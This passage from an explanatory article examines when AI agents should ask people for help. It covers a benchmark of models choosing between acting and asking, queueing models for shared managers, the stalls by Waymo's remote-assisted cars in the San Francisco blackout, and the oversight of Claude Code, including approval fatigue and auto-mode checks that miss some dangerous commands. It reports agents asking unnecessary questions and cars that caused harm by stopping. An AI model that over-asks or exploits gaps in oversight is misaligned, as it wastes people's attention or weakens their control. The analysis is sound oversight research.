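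Every model handed over fewer decisions when the hint was more accurate, but the models differed greatly in how accurate it had to be. The table shows the accuracy at which each model handed over half of its decisions. The last column gives the cost of an error that would justify that threshold if a question costs $5.

| Model | Accuracy at which it hands over half its decisions | Error cost that would justify this |
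|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Six of these models would act too readily on the $500 invoice, where the right threshold is 99%. The other two would hand over more than half of their decisions even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its manufacturer predicted its threshold. The models weren't wrong, since nobody had told them what an error cost. But a company that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often its staff get questions.

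The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. Without the hints, their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some comments, even though its average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%.

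DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that an error was four times as bad as a question, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% confident of being right. Without this information or extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking in 62.0% of cases. Giving it the information raised this only to 63.9%, and extended reasoning alone left it at 61.9%. Combining the two raised it to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the combination raised the rate from 64.7% to 87.1%.

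Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and comparing the result with the cost of a question. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the same arithmetic with it. At a cost ratio of four, it was right in only 48% to 68% of these cases. The model had learned to apply the break-even rule, but not to estimate the probability used in it. The training also covered cost ratios only up to 50, half the ratio for the invoice and far below that for an irreversible loss.

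### One person, many agents

The break-even rule assumes a fixed penalty for asking a question. When several agents share one person, the penalty depends on which other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and lack one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search old records for the date or do other work on the purchase, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

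An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds for failed searches, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching while it waits for the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the manager is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and finding the date saves 3, the combined cost of an answer and the average wait. After four failed searches, the next one has a 4.3% chance of success and saves 0.13 on average, which is more than it costs. After five, the chance is 2.2% and the average saving is 0.07, so the agent just waits.

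The agent should wait longer to ask for help when interrupting the manager costs more. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. At a cost of 8, it asks after three failed searches, and at 60, after six.

One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose a single search would settle whether the date is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is. A search costs 0.1, while an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1. The manager is again available half the time. The expected total costs are then:

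| Other work left | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search before asking the manager, because it would otherwise be idle while it waited for an answer. An agent with work left should ask at once, because it can work while the manager answers, whereas a search would delay the work. The manager then has a 75% chance of having to answer, instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

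The manager also cannot choose the next question by scoring each one separately, because the best choice depends on which other agents are waiting. Suppose agent A's task is urgent, but A will probably find its answer in the records, while agent B's task is less urgent and B will probably find nothing. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer A first. If a third agent is also waiting and can get its answer only from the manager, the manager should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for the third agent.

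Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, including always asking. They also tested it with language-model agents that chose suppliers, and compared it with a method that ignored the queue. When searches were expensive and the manager was rarely available, their method cost 11.2% less on average, though there were only ten trials and the saving varied widely. When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, the two methods cost the same.

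In this model, an agent never acts on a guess, and waiting does no harm beyond the delay. The results therefore show how to save a person's time when stopping is safe, but they don't cover how much risk an agent should take when stopping is dangerous.

### Seventy helpers for three thousand cars

Driverless taxis already share human helpers on a large scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each helper must have had fewer than 43 cars on the road, since some cars are always parked or charging. When a car sends a question, a helper gives advice, which the car can accept or reject. The helpers do not drive the cars, and they do not watch them continuously.

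With seventy helpers on duty around the clock, Waymo had 11,760 hours of their time a week for more than 400,000 rides. That is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for questions. The cars drove over four million miles a week. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, having one person watch each moving car would take about 200,000 hours a week, or 17 times as many.

*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, so the February ratio may be out of date.

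The helpers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies Markey questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In the break-even rule, q is therefore below 1, and asking for help will sometimes make a car less safe if it trusts its helper completely.

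### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told the city's supervisors that the cars managed the first hours without much trouble. The requests built up as the power cut lasted into the evening.

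Such a system can jam quickly. Suppose ten helpers each need 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They serve 200 cars that each ask once every 20 minutes, which makes about ten questions a minute. When the lights go out, each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The helpers can still answer only 20 questions a minute, which is enough to keep 100 cars moving. The other 100 stand still, each for about five minutes at a time.

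Autonomous vehicles in San Francisco caused harm by stopping. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports more than 1,500 stalls at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

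Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car stopped and asked for help as intended, but the designers had set the cost of a question for a day when few cars needed help. If waiting in the road raises that cost from $5 to $50, the break-even risk for a $500 error rises from 1% to 10%, and a car should cross more junctions by itself. Those crossings are as dangerous as before, so a shortage of helpers makes the fleet less safe even if every car follows the rule.

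A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free certain cars first. They could not do this well if they treated each request separately. Wang and colleagues likewise concluded that questions waiting for an answer in their model could not be handled well separately.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the supervisors that it now sorts problems by priority. The first change reduces questions in the next power cut, but another event that leaves many cars needing help at once could still overload the helpers.

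### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, which rises to more than 40% after 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

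Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked about exactly these actions, a person would get one question for every 125 actions. These figures come from Claude's reading of the records, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

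### Approval fatigue

Asking more often can make people check each question less carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code used to ask its users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

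Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's commands. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

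Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. But the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Willison, a software developer who commented on the study, agrees that constant approvals do not keep people safe but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

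Fatigue raises the break-even threshold for asking a question. If a person notices only a share s of the mistakes, a question prevents an average loss of s · p · L, so it is worth asking only when p is above c/(s · L). For the $500 invoice, the threshold rises from 1% to about 7% when s is 13.6%, and to 20% when s is 5%.

Each extra question also lowers s, the chance that the person catches a dangerous action when asked about it. Suppose one of an agent's 100 actions is dangerous. If the agent asks only about the ten that look most suspicious, and these include the dangerous one 90% of the time, a person who catches 17% of the dangerous actions they are asked about will stop it about 15% of the time. If the agent asks about all 100 and the dangerous one comes late in the session, the person will stop it about 5% of the time.

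The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users' attention is better spent reviewing plans than individual commands. One plan can cover dozens of commands, and reviewing it gives the user a reason to think about the whole task. A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so the agent still has to stop if the work departs from it.

### Asking, watching, sampling and reviewing

A person can also check a random sample of actions or review the work afterwards. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week to complete 100 tasks, and 0.8% of the actions are irreversible. A person needs 20 seconds to check an action and a minute to review a finished task.

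| Method | Human time per week | Mistakes it can still stop | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks before irreversible actions | 27 minutes | One-off irreversible mistakes | Those the agent does not recognise as risky |
| A person checks every action | 56 hours | Any that the person recognises in time | More and more as attention fades |
| A person checks a random 2% of actions | 67 minutes | Those that keep recurring | 98% of one-off mistakes |
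| A person reviews every finished task | 1 hour 40 minutes | Those that someone can still undo | Irreversible ones |

Asking for help takes the least human attention of these methods, but it depends on the agent's judgement, and the models in DelegationBench varied widely in how much irreversibility changed their decisions. Having a person check every action doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but the person's workload never falls unless a program takes over the checking. Saunders and colleagues calculated that training such a program takes many hours of human work, even for simple games.

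Sampling can reveal mistakes that an agent makes repeatedly. If the agent makes the same mistake 100 times, there is an 87% chance that the sample includes at least one instance. On average, the mistake will have happened about 50 times by the time it is first sampled, which is acceptable for a badly named file but not for a leaked password. Sampling also provides the error rate needed for the break-even rule, although 200 checks without a mistake show only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

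Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works well when those actions are delayed. With Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, a daily review would take less than two hours a week, and the reviewer could undo mistakes that the agent would otherwise have had to avoid by asking first.

### More autonomy or more oversight?

Anthropic argues that agents could work more independently than their users currently let them, and that a law requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with the testers supports the second claim, since people who approve everything stop very little. More independence also has direct benefits. At companies that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Stopping to ask can also cause harm, as it did during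 the power cut in San Francisco.

The case for more oversight is based on rare, serious mistakes, which are easy to miss in averages. An automated check that misjudges one kind of command may misjudge it for every user, whereas different people make different mistakes. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, but usually after the agent has started to act, which is too late if it has already sent an email. Companies that sell agents or rides also have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Markey's office argues that lawmakers should set safety standards for remote help, because each company now decides for itself how long a delay is acceptable and which qualifications its helpers need.

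The evidence favours asking people fewer questions about routine, reversible steps, which they almost always approve, but it does not support removing people from irreversible decisions. The testers did poorly on a stream of mostly harmless requests, and the study did not measure how well people judge a few important ones.

Outsiders cannot yet check whether companies have struck the right balance. All seven driverless-car companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their helpers step in. According to the SFCTA, Waymo declined at the hearing on the power cut to give its fleet-wide ratio of helpers to cars or to say when it would be able to answer faster. It had published its worldwide staffing figure two weeks earlier, but without the number of requests, outsiders cannot work out how many cars would be left waiting in the next power cut.
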